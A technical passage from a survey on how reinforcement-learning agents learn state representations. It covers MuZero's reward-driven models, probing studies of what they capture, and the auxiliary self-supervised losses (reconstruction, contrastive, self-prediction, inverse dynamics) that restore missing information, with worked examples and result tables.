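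| $\ell^v$ | value | the final result in board games; in Atari, the next $n$ rewards plus a value estimate from the search |
| $\ell^p$ | policy | the share of the search's visits that each action got |
| $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | nothing | none; it keeps the weights $\theta$ small |

The observation is only an input to the encoder $h$. No loss term uses it as a target, and none is a self-prediction loss. Gradients still pass back through $g$ into $h$, so the encoder has to supply what the model needs to predict rewards and values several actions ahead.

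Grimm and colleagues show that, in a slightly simplified version of MuZero, the training loss times a constant is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence. The bound covers only the policy that collected the data, whereas the guarantee for planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy. When they added a loss for the values of stored past policies, the median score on 57 Atari games rose slightly.

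### When predicting reward is enough

Predicting reward alone is sometimes enough to recover the whole state. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost (a negative reward). They prove that an encoder trained only to predict cumulative cost recovers the best available estimate of the state, up to a change of coordinates, and that a finite amount of data is enough to learn a near-optimal controller. The proof assumes that every direction of the state eventually affects the cost. A cart's speed meets this condition even if the cost depends only on position, because speed changes later positions, but the colour of a wall doesn't meet it because it never affects the cost.

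The analysis also shows a weakness in how MuZero learns dynamics. A quadratic cost can stay the same when the hidden state rotates, so a dynamics network trained to predict the cost one step ahead may output next states that are rotated relative to the encoder's. Tian and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead or explicitly aligning the coordinates.

Random environments cause another difficulty if the model is also random. Suppose a coin flip leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A correct model flips its own coin, which disagrees with the real one half of the time, so the average squared error in value is 0.5. A wrong model that always predicts a state worth 0.6 has an average squared error of $0.5\times0.36+0.5\times0.16=0.26$. The wrong model therefore has the lower loss, and more data won't change that. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware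 Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this bias affects the whole family of losses that includes MuZero's, and they correct the model's part of it by subtracting an estimate of the variance. MuZero's standard dynamics network avoids the problem because it is deterministic. The paper also shows that a deterministic model can be enough for correct one-step values in a random environment.

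### How accurate is MuZero's model in practice?

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents for Cart Pole, 30 for Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 for Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted reward in the environment with the total that the model predicted:

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_t^{\,k}\Big|.$$

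Here $\hat r_t^{\,k}$ is the reward the model predicts for the step taken at time $t+k$. This quantity does not use the value head, so it measures the model itself.

For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The longest horizons, 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, were no longer than the sequences the model had trained on. So the model was not value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

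He and colleagues then ranked all possible action sequences of 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three, the error grew as the sequences became less likely. This trend seemed to get clearer with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

They also used models from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which makes it hard to find those better policies by searching with an early model. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

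The search does not treat all actions alike, though. At each point it follows the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\;\hat p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits and $\hat p$, the output of the policy head, serves as a prior. An action with a low prior gets few visits unless its estimated value is high. He and colleagues replaced the prior with equal probabilities to see whether the model could support an unguided search. They also replaced the value head with random play inside the model, so that good value estimates could not make up for a bad model.

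| Environment | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree, far below search with the true dynamics | beats the policy head alone |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | beats the policy head alone |
| Breakout | fails completely | does not beat the policy head alone |

Their explanation is that the prior keeps the search near actions the agent would normally take, where the model is most accurate. When they checked this in Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller on the paths the search followed with the prior. They speculate that the model helps MuZero mostly by giving it a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by finding better plans.

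This test was harder than normal play. With its value head, MuZero's search did substantially better than the policy head alone throughout training. The environments were deterministic and fully observable. The agents had no auxiliary losses, so He and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to versions of MuZero that use them.

### Playing well with an inaccurate model

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into observations. The decoded boards were accurate in Go and Gomoku (five in a row). In Atari games, small objects disappeared or blurred, such as the ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The decoded images got worse with each step the model predicted ahead. They were also worse for positions from early in training, which were unfamiliar to the final agent.

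The Breakout agent still averaged 359 points, which would be hard to do without some information about the ball. The ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels, so omitting it barely increases a decoder's reconstruction error. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues more generally that the same probe cannot be used to evaluate a representation meant for forecasting and one meant for making decisions. A poor reconstruction counts against MuZero's model only if the missing detail affects the values of the plans MuZero has to compare.

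Search also tolerates some error, because it averages the values of many simulated positions. Guei and colleagues found that overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled in Go, and that the errors stayed bounded in Pong. But with thousands of simulations per move, performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, while it kept improving in the two board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar difference. In Go, MuZero's search did about as well as a search that used the real rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations.

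### Models that predict observations

The two simulators that Zhang probed learn to predict what the screen will show. IRIS converts each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, which means removing noise step by step. These are the best linear probe results for Breakout, as $R^2$, where a negative number is worse than always guessing the average:

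| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score were already readable from the pixels, so the ball is the only evidence that the models made anything easier to read. Its vertical position stayed hard to read, even though both models have to predict the whole screen. In Pong, which has no bricks, both models reached at least 0.95 for the ball. Predicting observations favours a broad representation of what is on the screen, but it can represent small objects poorly, even when they matter a lot to the game.

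Zhang also shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probes' directions, and larger shifts changed the predictions more. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions gave that a model uses the information a probe finds, because Zhang did not test random directions for comparison, and a large shift in almost any direction might have a similar effect.

### Adding self-supervision to MuZero

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, adds the self-prediction that MuZero's loss lacks. Its consistency loss pulls the predicted state $g(z_t,a_t)$ towards $h(o_{t+1})$, the encoding of the next screen, which gives the model a target of several hundred numbers at each step in place of a few scalars. The agents had about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, and a score of 1 is human level:

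| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |

EfficientZero has two other improvements, to its reward prediction and its value targets, but removing the consistency loss hurt most.

Ye and colleagues then froze the networks and trained decoders to reconstruct the screen from the hidden states. The decoders reconstructed the current screen well for both versions, but after even one step in the model they produced recognisable images only for the version with the consistency loss. Without that loss, the encoder had therefore kept the information, and the problem began in the dynamics network. That network may have lost the information or changed it into a form the decoder could not read, as with the rotated coordinates in linear control. Ye and colleagues favour the explanation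 that the hidden states of the encoder and the dynamics network did not match.

Ankesh Anand, who also led the Atari probing study, tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones:

| Agent | Score on new levels (maximum 1) |
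|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, with a MuZero-like model as an extra training task | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero + self-prediction | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish the frame that actually came next from unrelated frames. The second row fits He and colleagues' speculation, since learning the model improved the score even though the agent in that row never used it for planning.

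To test what information plain MuZero's hidden state contained, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on it, with a stop-gradient so that the decoder couldn't influence the model. In the game Chaser, the decoder could recover the player's character's precise position from the hidden state at the current step, but not from the state the model predicted five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss added to MuZero's training, it could recover the position from both. The character's position clearly matters for reward, so value equivalence doesn't justify omitting it. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex environments even the dynamics relevant to the task may be hard to learn from reward alone.

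### Missing information or narrow data?

A model can be wrong because its hidden state lacks a variable or because its training data rarely includes the relevant actions. In the lamp game, an agent that always chooses Go collects no data on Press, so its model may predict the value of Press badly. Training on a thousand presses would fix that, but the hidden state could still omit the lamp, because none of the model's targets depends on the lamp unless the agent's policy does.

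Narrow data seems to explain He and colleagues' results on unlikely action sequences. Narrow data can also cause the encoder to leave out information, since the loss only trains it to make distinctions that matter for the actions in the data. The data covered the agent's own policy well, so the growing error on that policy needs another explanation, such as small errors that build up from step to step.

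Procgen gives better evidence, because Anand and colleagues varied both the number of training levels and the loss. With only 10 levels, self-supervision barely improved the scores on new levels, so the weak training signal was not the whole problem. Narrow data wasn't either, because with 100 or more levels, plain MuZero still scored much lower than MuZero with self-supervision.

Neither remedy was enough when the reward was new. On robot-arm tasks outside the training set, MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time after training on 10 tasks and 17.7% after training on 45. With reconstruction, the rates were 25.0% and 18.5%. Anand and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including data biased towards the training tasks and features that over-represent information relevant to those tasks. The agent also has to discover what the new reward is, and it cannot learn that from even an accurate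 model of the dynamics.

None of these studies ran the more direct test of freezing a trained MuZero encoder and retraining only the dynamics and prediction networks on a wide range of actions. Errors that disappeared after retraining would have come from narrow data or poor fitting, while errors that persisted would suggest that the encoder had dropped information.

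## What do auxiliary self-supervised losses put back, and what do they miss?

Self-supervision helped MuZero, but an agent doesn't need a world model to benefit from it. Any deep reinforcement learning agent can train its encoder on a weighted sum of losses,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ stands for the value and policy losses. Both gradients reach the encoder at every step, and $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary one counts.

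Researchers introduced most of these losses to help agents learn from less experience. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022), a review of more than 100 publications, attributes the field's need for large amounts of data partly to its reliance on reward alone, which indicates how good a decision was but not which decision would have been better. Auxiliary losses may also improve grounding, the degree to which a representation tracks what is in the environment, whether or not it affects reward. How much they improve it depends on what they train the network to predict.

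### Reconstruction

A reconstruction loss needs a decoder $D$, a network that turns the features $z$ back into an observation. The loss compares the result with the real observation $o$, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(D(z)_i-o_i\big)^2.$$

In the column-of-cells example, the feature $z_2$, which recorded the wall's colour, received no gradient from the value loss. Suppose we add a decoder that computes the redness of one wall pixel as $0.5\,z_2$. If $z_2=0.7$, the decoder outputs 0.35, but the true redness is 1. Before averaging over the pixels, the signal that reaches $z_2$ is $(1-0.35)\times0.5=0.325$, so training changes the encoder to represent the colour more clearly.

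If the reconstruction loss reached zero, the features would contain everything in the observation. It rarely does, and mistakes on small objects add little to it. Leaving out a one-pixel ball adds a fortieth as much error as leaving out a 40-pixel car of the same brightness. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also penalizes the information in the features, so leaving out the ball can lower its total loss. An encoder that receives the last few frames but only has to reconstruct the latest one also need not keep the ball's speed.

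*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang et al., 2021) added a reconstruction loss to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous control. VAEs made training unstable, so the paper used a deterministic autoencoder instead. The resulting agent, SAC+AE, matched the best model-free and model-based agents of the time on simulated control tasks.

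### Contrastive learning

A contrastive loss replaces the drawing with a multiple-choice test. The network sees the features of one frame and has to pick out the frame that came next from a set of candidates. The most common version is InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp f(z_t,z_{t+1})}{\sum_{j}\exp f(z_t,z_j)},\qquad f(z,z')=z^\top W z'.$$

The sum runs over all candidates, including the correct one, and $W$ is a matrix learned along with the encoder. Suppose that, of four candidates, the correct one has a score of 2 and the others have 0. The network then gives the correct frame a probability of 0.71. Training raises the correct frame's score in proportion to the remaining 0.29 and lowers the other scores.

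If the encoder finds a feature that raises the correct candidate's score to 6, its probability becomes 0.993 and the gradient almost vanishes. This is gradient starvation again, and features with many possible values cause it most easily. A clock with 60 settings rules out nearly every wrong candidate, while a door that is open or shut rules out about half.

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) contrasts random crops instead of successive frames. Two crops of the same frame form the correct pair, and crops of other frames are the wrong candidates. After 100,000 steps, it scored 1.9 times as high as earlier pixel-based methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 1.2 times as high on Atari. The agent's value and policy losses also used cropped images, so these scores alone do not show how much the contrastive loss contributed. That loss favours features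 that cropping preserves, which include a distinctive background but may exclude an object's exact position in the frame.

### What the two kinds of loss capture in Atari

Anand and colleagues built their Atari probing benchmark mainly to compare losses like these. They trained encoders with the same architecture on frames from random play, without reward, and then fitted linear probes to 256 features. Two of the encoders learned by modelling pixels, a VAE and a network that predicts the next frame. Two used contrastive losses. One of these, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), matches the features of a frame with those of a later one. The other is ST-DIM, the loss that Anand and colleagues propose. These are the mean F1 scores over 22 games:

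| Variables | Untrained | VAE | Next frame | CPC | ST-DIM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The agent's position | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
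| Mean over games | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The VAE did worse on average than a network with random weights. Most of the gap comes from two games, Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge, and the two encoders were nearly even in the other 20. Still, training the VAE didn't make the game state any easier to read. Both pixel-based encoders did badly on small objects, which Anand and colleagues attribute to the small share of pixels those objects occupy.

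The linear probes may favour the contrastive losses. The score $f$ is linear in each set of features, which encourages the encoder to store information in a form that a linear probe can read, whereas a VAE's decoder can use information that is encoded nonlinearly. The VAE's features may therefore contain more information than its probe results show.

Boxing, a game with a countdown clock on the screen, shows how differently the losses distribute their attention:

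| Variable | VAE | Next frame | CPC | ST-DIM without patches | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Player's score | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Opponent's score | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Player, horizontal | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Player, vertical | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Opponent, horizontal | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
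| Opponent, vertical | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

CPC captured the clock but almost entirely missed the vertical positions of the boxers. The clock alone identifies the right frame, so the encoder could reach a low loss without learning where the boxers were. Next-frame prediction did worst on the clock and the player's score, which change few pixels, and much better on the boxers, which are large.

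ST-DIM avoids the shortcut by running the multiple-choice test separately for each patch of the screen, about a sixteenth of the picture. It matches a patch of the next frame with the features of the whole current frame and with the same patch in the current frame. The clock does not appear in the patches where the boxers fight, so knowing the time hardly helps match them. Without the patches, the same method again captured the clock but not the boxers.

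ST-DIM still recovered the boxers' vertical positions poorly, and in the game River Raid it barely beat the untrained network (0.36 against 0.34). Anand and colleagues suggest combining pixel losses with contrastive losses because their weaknesses are complementary.

### Self-prediction

Self-prediction replaces the next observation with its features. A small network $g$ receives the current features and the action, and the loss measures how far its output is from the encoding of what actually came next:

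$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=\big\|g(\phi(o_t),a_t)-\bar\phi(o_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

The bar again marks a stop-gradient. In a training step, the agent encodes two successive frames, predicts the second encoding from the first, and adjusts $g$ and the encoder to bring the prediction closer to the target.

The best-known early example is SPR (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*). SPR predicts its own features up to five steps ahead and measures the error by cosine similarity. With about two hours of play per Atari game, it reached a median score of 0.415 (human level is 1), 55% better than the previous best.

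The encoder may leave out anything it does not need for predicting the features it already has, such as the lamp in the earlier example. A squared-error loss can also miss differences between random outcomes. Its best prediction is the average of the possible next encodings, so it does not separate a state that leads to a safe middle outcome from one that leads to either extreme with equal probability. Ni and colleagues distinguish predicting the expected next representation from the stronger condition of predicting its whole distribution. Losses that compare distributions can separate these two states.

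Theory also predicts which features win when there is only room for a few. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, summarise a result by Tang and colleagues for features that stay perpendicular and of fixed length. If $\Phi$ holds the features of all states and $P$ the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, self-prediction in effect maximises

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big((\Phi^\top P\,\Phi)^\top(\Phi^\top P\,\Phi)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi^\top\Phi=I.$$

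The solution spans the leading eigenvectors of $P$, which TD learning also tends to pick up. Suppose the transitions are symmetric and three eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 1, 0.9 and 0.2. An encoder with two features keeps the first two. The third might represent a warning light that switches on and off almost at random, and the encoder would drop it even if the agent's survival depended on it. A value loss would then have to supply that feature.

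### How a stop-gradient slows collapse

A constant encoder makes self-prediction perfect but useless. The two-room example shows how training can drift toward one. The agent stays in its room with probability 0.75 and changes rooms otherwise. Suppose a single feature is $c$ in the left room and $-c$ in the right. From the left room, its average next value is $0.75c-0.25c=0.5c$, so the best predictor multiplies the feature by 0.5. Because the moves are random, this predictor still has an average squared error of $0.75c^2$.

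The predictor can't reduce this error further, but the encoder can, by shrinking $c$. If the gradient flows through both the prediction and the target, one step of size 0.1 takes $c$ from 1 to $1-0.1\times1.5=0.85$. Repeated steps take $c$ towards 0, where the encoder gives the rooms the same representation.

With a stop-gradient, the gradient flows only through the prediction. The prediction already equals the average target, so the average gradient is zero and $c$ stays at 1. This holds only if the predictor stays fitted to the encoder as the encoder changes. If the predictor multiplied by 0.8 instead, it would overshoot the average target, and the same step would shrink $c$ to about 0.95. A stop-gradient also can't create a distinction, so if $c$ starts at 0, it stays at 0.

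Many agents take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\phi$ follow the current ones:

$$\bar\phi\leftarrow\tau\bar\phi+(1-\tau)\phi.$$

With $\tau=0.99$, the copy moves 1% of the way toward the current encoder at each update. If one bad step shrinks $c$ to 0.85, the target's feature falls only to about 0.9985, and the next step pulls $c$ back up. According to Ni and colleagues, SPR and TD-MPC use such a copy, while EfficientZero uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient, which corresponds to $\tau=0$. The original DeepMDP let the gradient flow into the target and relied on its value and reward losses to rule out the constant solution.

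Features can also lose some directions without becoming constant. Song and colleagues study this in agents that reuse their data heavily, with 20 training updates for each step in the environment instead of one. They add two terms to the self-prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}=\frac1d\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\,1-\operatorname{std}(z_j)\big),\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{red}}=\frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b=1}^{N}z_{b,i}\,z_{b,j}\Big)^2.$$

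The first penalises any of the $d$ features that varies too little across a batch of $N$ samples. The second penalises pairs of features that carry the same information. They tested this on 11 simulated robot tasks and divided each score by that of the corresponding base agent with one update per step:

| Agent | 1 update | 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| TD7, which already uses self-prediction | 1.00 | 1.02 |
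| TD7 + both terms | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation + both terms | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| SimbaV2, which has no self-prediction | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| SimbaV2 + self-prediction | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| SimbaV2 + self-prediction + both terms | 1.15 | 1.38 |

The extra terms clearly helped TD7 at 20 updates. For SimbaV2, self-prediction brought most of the improvement, and the further rise from 1.34 to 1.38 is well within the uncertainty. On one humanoid task, TD7's weakest feature directions fell to nearly zero at 20 updates, and the extra terms prevented this.

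Neither term ties the features to the environment. Independent random numbers would satisfy both terms, because they would vary enough and not duplicate each other, but they would contain nothing about the state. Information about the state has to come from self-prediction or reward. Song and colleagues also give SimbaV2's actor and critic the original state alongside the learned features, in case the encoder loses fine detail.

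Their second term omits the usual step of first subtracting each feature's average. They argue that subtraction would remove the leading eigenvector, which they associate with global information about the dynamics. But this eigenvector has the same value in every state, so removing it cannot make two states harder to tell apart. Subtracting the average did hurt performance on the one task where they tried it, perhaps because it makes training harder.

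### Inverse dynamics

An inverse-dynamics loss runs the prediction the other way. From two successive observations, a head has to infer which action the agent took between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=-\log \hat p\big(a_t\mid\phi(o_t),\phi(o_{t+1})\big).$$

Suppose the agent steered left and the head gives "left" a probability of 0.6. The loss is $-\log 0.6\approx0.51$, and the gradient strengthens the features that reveal the turn, such as the car's position in the two frames. A constant encoder can't solve this task, because its features would be the same whichever way the agent steered.

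The encoder need not keep things the agent doesn't control, such as clouds, a clock or a passing train, because they look the same whichever way the agent steers. Dropping them helps when they are only distractions, but the encoder may also drop a falling rock, which the agent has to avoid. Anand and colleagues draw a similar contrast between EMI and ST-DIM. EMI, which maximises the information shared by features and actions, captures the factors the agent controls, while ST-DIM aims to capture everything that changes over time, including enemies.

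Even information about things the agent controls is sure to be kept only if the head requires it to identify actions. In the lamp game, changes in the lamp are enough to identify every action, because Press flips the lamp and Go does not. An encoder could therefore record only the lamp and lose the location, on which all the rewards depend. A value loss requires the location but not the lamp, so the two losses together would preserve both in this game.

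### Extra rewards and measurements

The remaining family gives the agent more things to predict of the kind it already predicts. For extra reward signals $r^{(k)}$, each with its own Q-head, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}=\sum_k\Big(r^{(k)}+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q^{(k)}(z',a')-Q^{(k)}(z,a)\Big)^2,$$

where the bar has the same meaning as before. A training step works like an ordinary step of Q-learning, repeated for each signal. The encoder must then keep every distinction that affects any of these values, but no others. An extra reward for having the lamp on, for instance, would force it to keep the lamp.

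*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, the classic case. UNREAL added heads that learn to change the pixels in different parts of the screen as much as possible, and another that predicts from recent frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. It averaged 880% of expert human performance on Atari and 87% in three-dimensional mazes, where it learned ten times faster than its predecessor. The pixel tasks favour whatever helps the agent change the picture, so a small object that hardly alters the picture contributes little to them.

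The extra target can also be a measurement $m_t$, such as a position or a speed, with the loss $\|\hat m(z_t)-m_t\|^2$. If the agent is 6 squares east and 8 north of its starting point and the head $\hat m$ outputs 3 and 4, the squared error is $3^2+4^2=25$. The gradient then pushes the features to represent a position farther from the start.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually direct test of what such a loss adds. Its agents forage in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and see only a 9 by 11 window at a time. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and their reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. Each agent is a recurrent network trained with PPO, with an extra head that predicts the agent's position relative to its starting point.

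A linear decoder could recover positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future from these agents' recurrent features better than a baseline based on average movement. Without the position loss, decoding fell to the baseline. The reward loss alone did not produce a decodable map of positions, although finding the way back to food would seem to require one. Removing the position loss hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones, where an agent can apparently manage without knowing its position.

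This result qualifies the paper's claim that planning-like behaviour emerges purely from the dynamics of model-free agents, because the memory of places that the decoder found depended on a loss designed to produce it. The form of the target also mattered. The head learned positions relative to the starting point, and the decoder could read positions relative to that point but not relative to the agent's own orientation.

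### The cost of keeping distractions

One objection is that reward-trained encoders should discard much of what they lose. Encoding the moving leaves behind a robot, like encoding the billboard in the argument for MuZero, can use up capacity that the task needs. This objection applies mainly to reconstruction losses, since self-prediction can ignore the leaves.

Luo and colleagues tested agents under such distractions in 370 combinations of tasks and noise. They added random numbers to the inputs of simulated robots, or replaced the background of the picture with photographs, videos or noise. Their main subject was a further kind of auxiliary loss, the behavioural metric. It trains the distance between two states' features to match the difference in their rewards and futures, in its simplest form

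$$d(z_1,z_2)\approx c_R\,|r_1-r_2|+c_T\,d(z_1',z_2'),$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are fixed weights. States that differ only in their background should then end up close together.

The benchmark compared five metric-based methods with plain SAC, which has no auxiliary loss, and with DeepMDP, here SAC with reward prediction and self-prediction. Luo and colleagues examined six tasks more closely. With layer normalisation, which rescales the features, four of the agents had these average scores out of 1,000:

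| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | RAP (metric) | SimSR (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balance | 980 | 995 | 982 | 980 |
| Finger, turn (easy) | 771 | 955 | 413 | 935 |
| Walker, run | 535 | 776 | 662 | 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 484 | 891 | 687 | 833 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 496 | 926 | 201 | 917 |
| Hopper, hop | 12 | 195 | 1 | 207 |

DeepMDP did about as well as SimSR, the best metric method on tasks without images, and SimSR's success depended heavily on its self-prediction loss. DeepMDP needed the normalisation to do this well, and scored only 168 on the harder finger task without it.

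To see how well an encoder filters out noise, Luo and colleagues defined a denoising factor,

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}.$$

The denoising factor is (Neg − Pos)/(Neg + Pos), where Pos is the average distance between the features of two observations that differ only in noise, and Neg is the average distance between the features of random pairs. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 4, the factor is 0.6. The study trained separate encoders on individual losses while a SAC agent collected the data. Self-prediction filtered noise better than the metric losses did, and adding a metric loss to it generally didn't help.

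Grey video backgrounds, the standard distraction in this line of work, were hardly more difficult than a clean background, even for SAC. Random noise in each background pixel was the hardest visual setting. None of the agents reconstructed its observations, so the study doesn't measure how much capacity reconstruction wastes. That waste doesn't always prevent good performance, since SAC+AE, which does reconstruct its observations, performed well with noisy ones in experiments by Yarats and colleagues.

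Auxiliary losses can also do harm when there are no distractions. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) used self-prediction in REPPO, an actor-critic method that learns only from its current policy's data. The loss was crucial in some environments and detrimental in others. On average, it mattered more when each round of training used 32,768 steps of experience instead of 131,072. Voelcker and colleagues conjecture that the loss helps the critic retain information when reward provides little, but interferes when reward is informative. That would fit the earlier evidence that features degrade most when reward is sparse, but they did not test the explanation.

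### Grounding in the target

An encoder scores a perfect 1 on the denoising factor if its output ignores the background completely and still varies with something else, even if it drops all but one of the relevant variables. Erasing the background is a success for an agent that will only ever need to run. But if someone later wants the robot to stop when a person appears in the background, the same encoder will not detect the person. The benchmark can label the background as noise only because its designers have already chosen the reward.

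An auxiliary loss therefore restores grounding only in what its target contains. Frames, crops, actions and map positions each capture different parts of the same environment, and a designer who chooses between them is guessing which parts will matter. Combining several losses covers more of the environment, but it adds loss weights to tune and increases competition for the same features. Auxiliary losses also can't teach the encoder about things outside the agent's experience. For example, if the agent never opens a drawer, none of its frames, actions or measurements reveals what is inside.

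## Should reward gradients reach the encoder at all?

An auxiliary loss usually trains the encoder alongside the value and policy losses, so both kinds of training signal compete for the same features. The alternative is to train the encoder on prediction alone and use reward to train only the heads.

With a prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, a value loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$ and encoder weights $\phi$, the gradient that the encoder receives is

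$$g=\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\beta\,\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}.$$

The weight $\beta$ scales the value loss. A policy loss would add a similar term. A stop-gradient between the encoder and the value head removes the value-loss term from the encoder's gradient, so only the head learns from the value errors.

### A bottleneck with room for one feature

Suppose an observation consists of two independent numbers, $x_1$ with variance 4 and $x_2$ with variance 1, and the value of a state is $x_2$. A representation with two features can hold both numbers, so reconstruction and value prediction don't conflict. With only one feature, the encoder outputs a mixture $z=a x_1+b x_2$, and linear heads use $z$ to reconstruct both numbers and predict the value.

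Let $p$ be the share of $z$'s variance that comes from $x_1$. The best linear heads then recover a fraction $p$ of the variance of $x_1$ and a fraction $1-p$ of the variance of $x_2$, which leaves the errors

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=4(1-p)+p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}=p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}=4+(\beta-3)\,p.$$

The joint loss is a straight line in $p$, so the best encoder is never a compromise:

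| The encoder keeps | Reconstruction error | Value error | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | $1+\beta$ |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The encoder keeps only $x_1$ when $\beta<3$ and only $x_2$ when $\beta>3$. Blocking reward gradients from the encoder corresponds to $\beta=0$. This preserves $x_1$, which accounts for four fifths of the variation in the agent's observations, but the value head can then do no better than predict the average. Strong reward gradients ($\beta>3$) make the value predictable, but the encoder then discards $x_1$.

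The switching point depends on the units of reward. If all rewards were ten times as large, the squared value errors would be 100 times as large, and the encoder would switch at $\beta=0.03$. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that avoids this problem. It learns a world model partly by reconstructing its observations, then practises inside the model. It predicts rewards and values by choosing among fixed bins, so the size of the gradient does not depend on the size of the reward.

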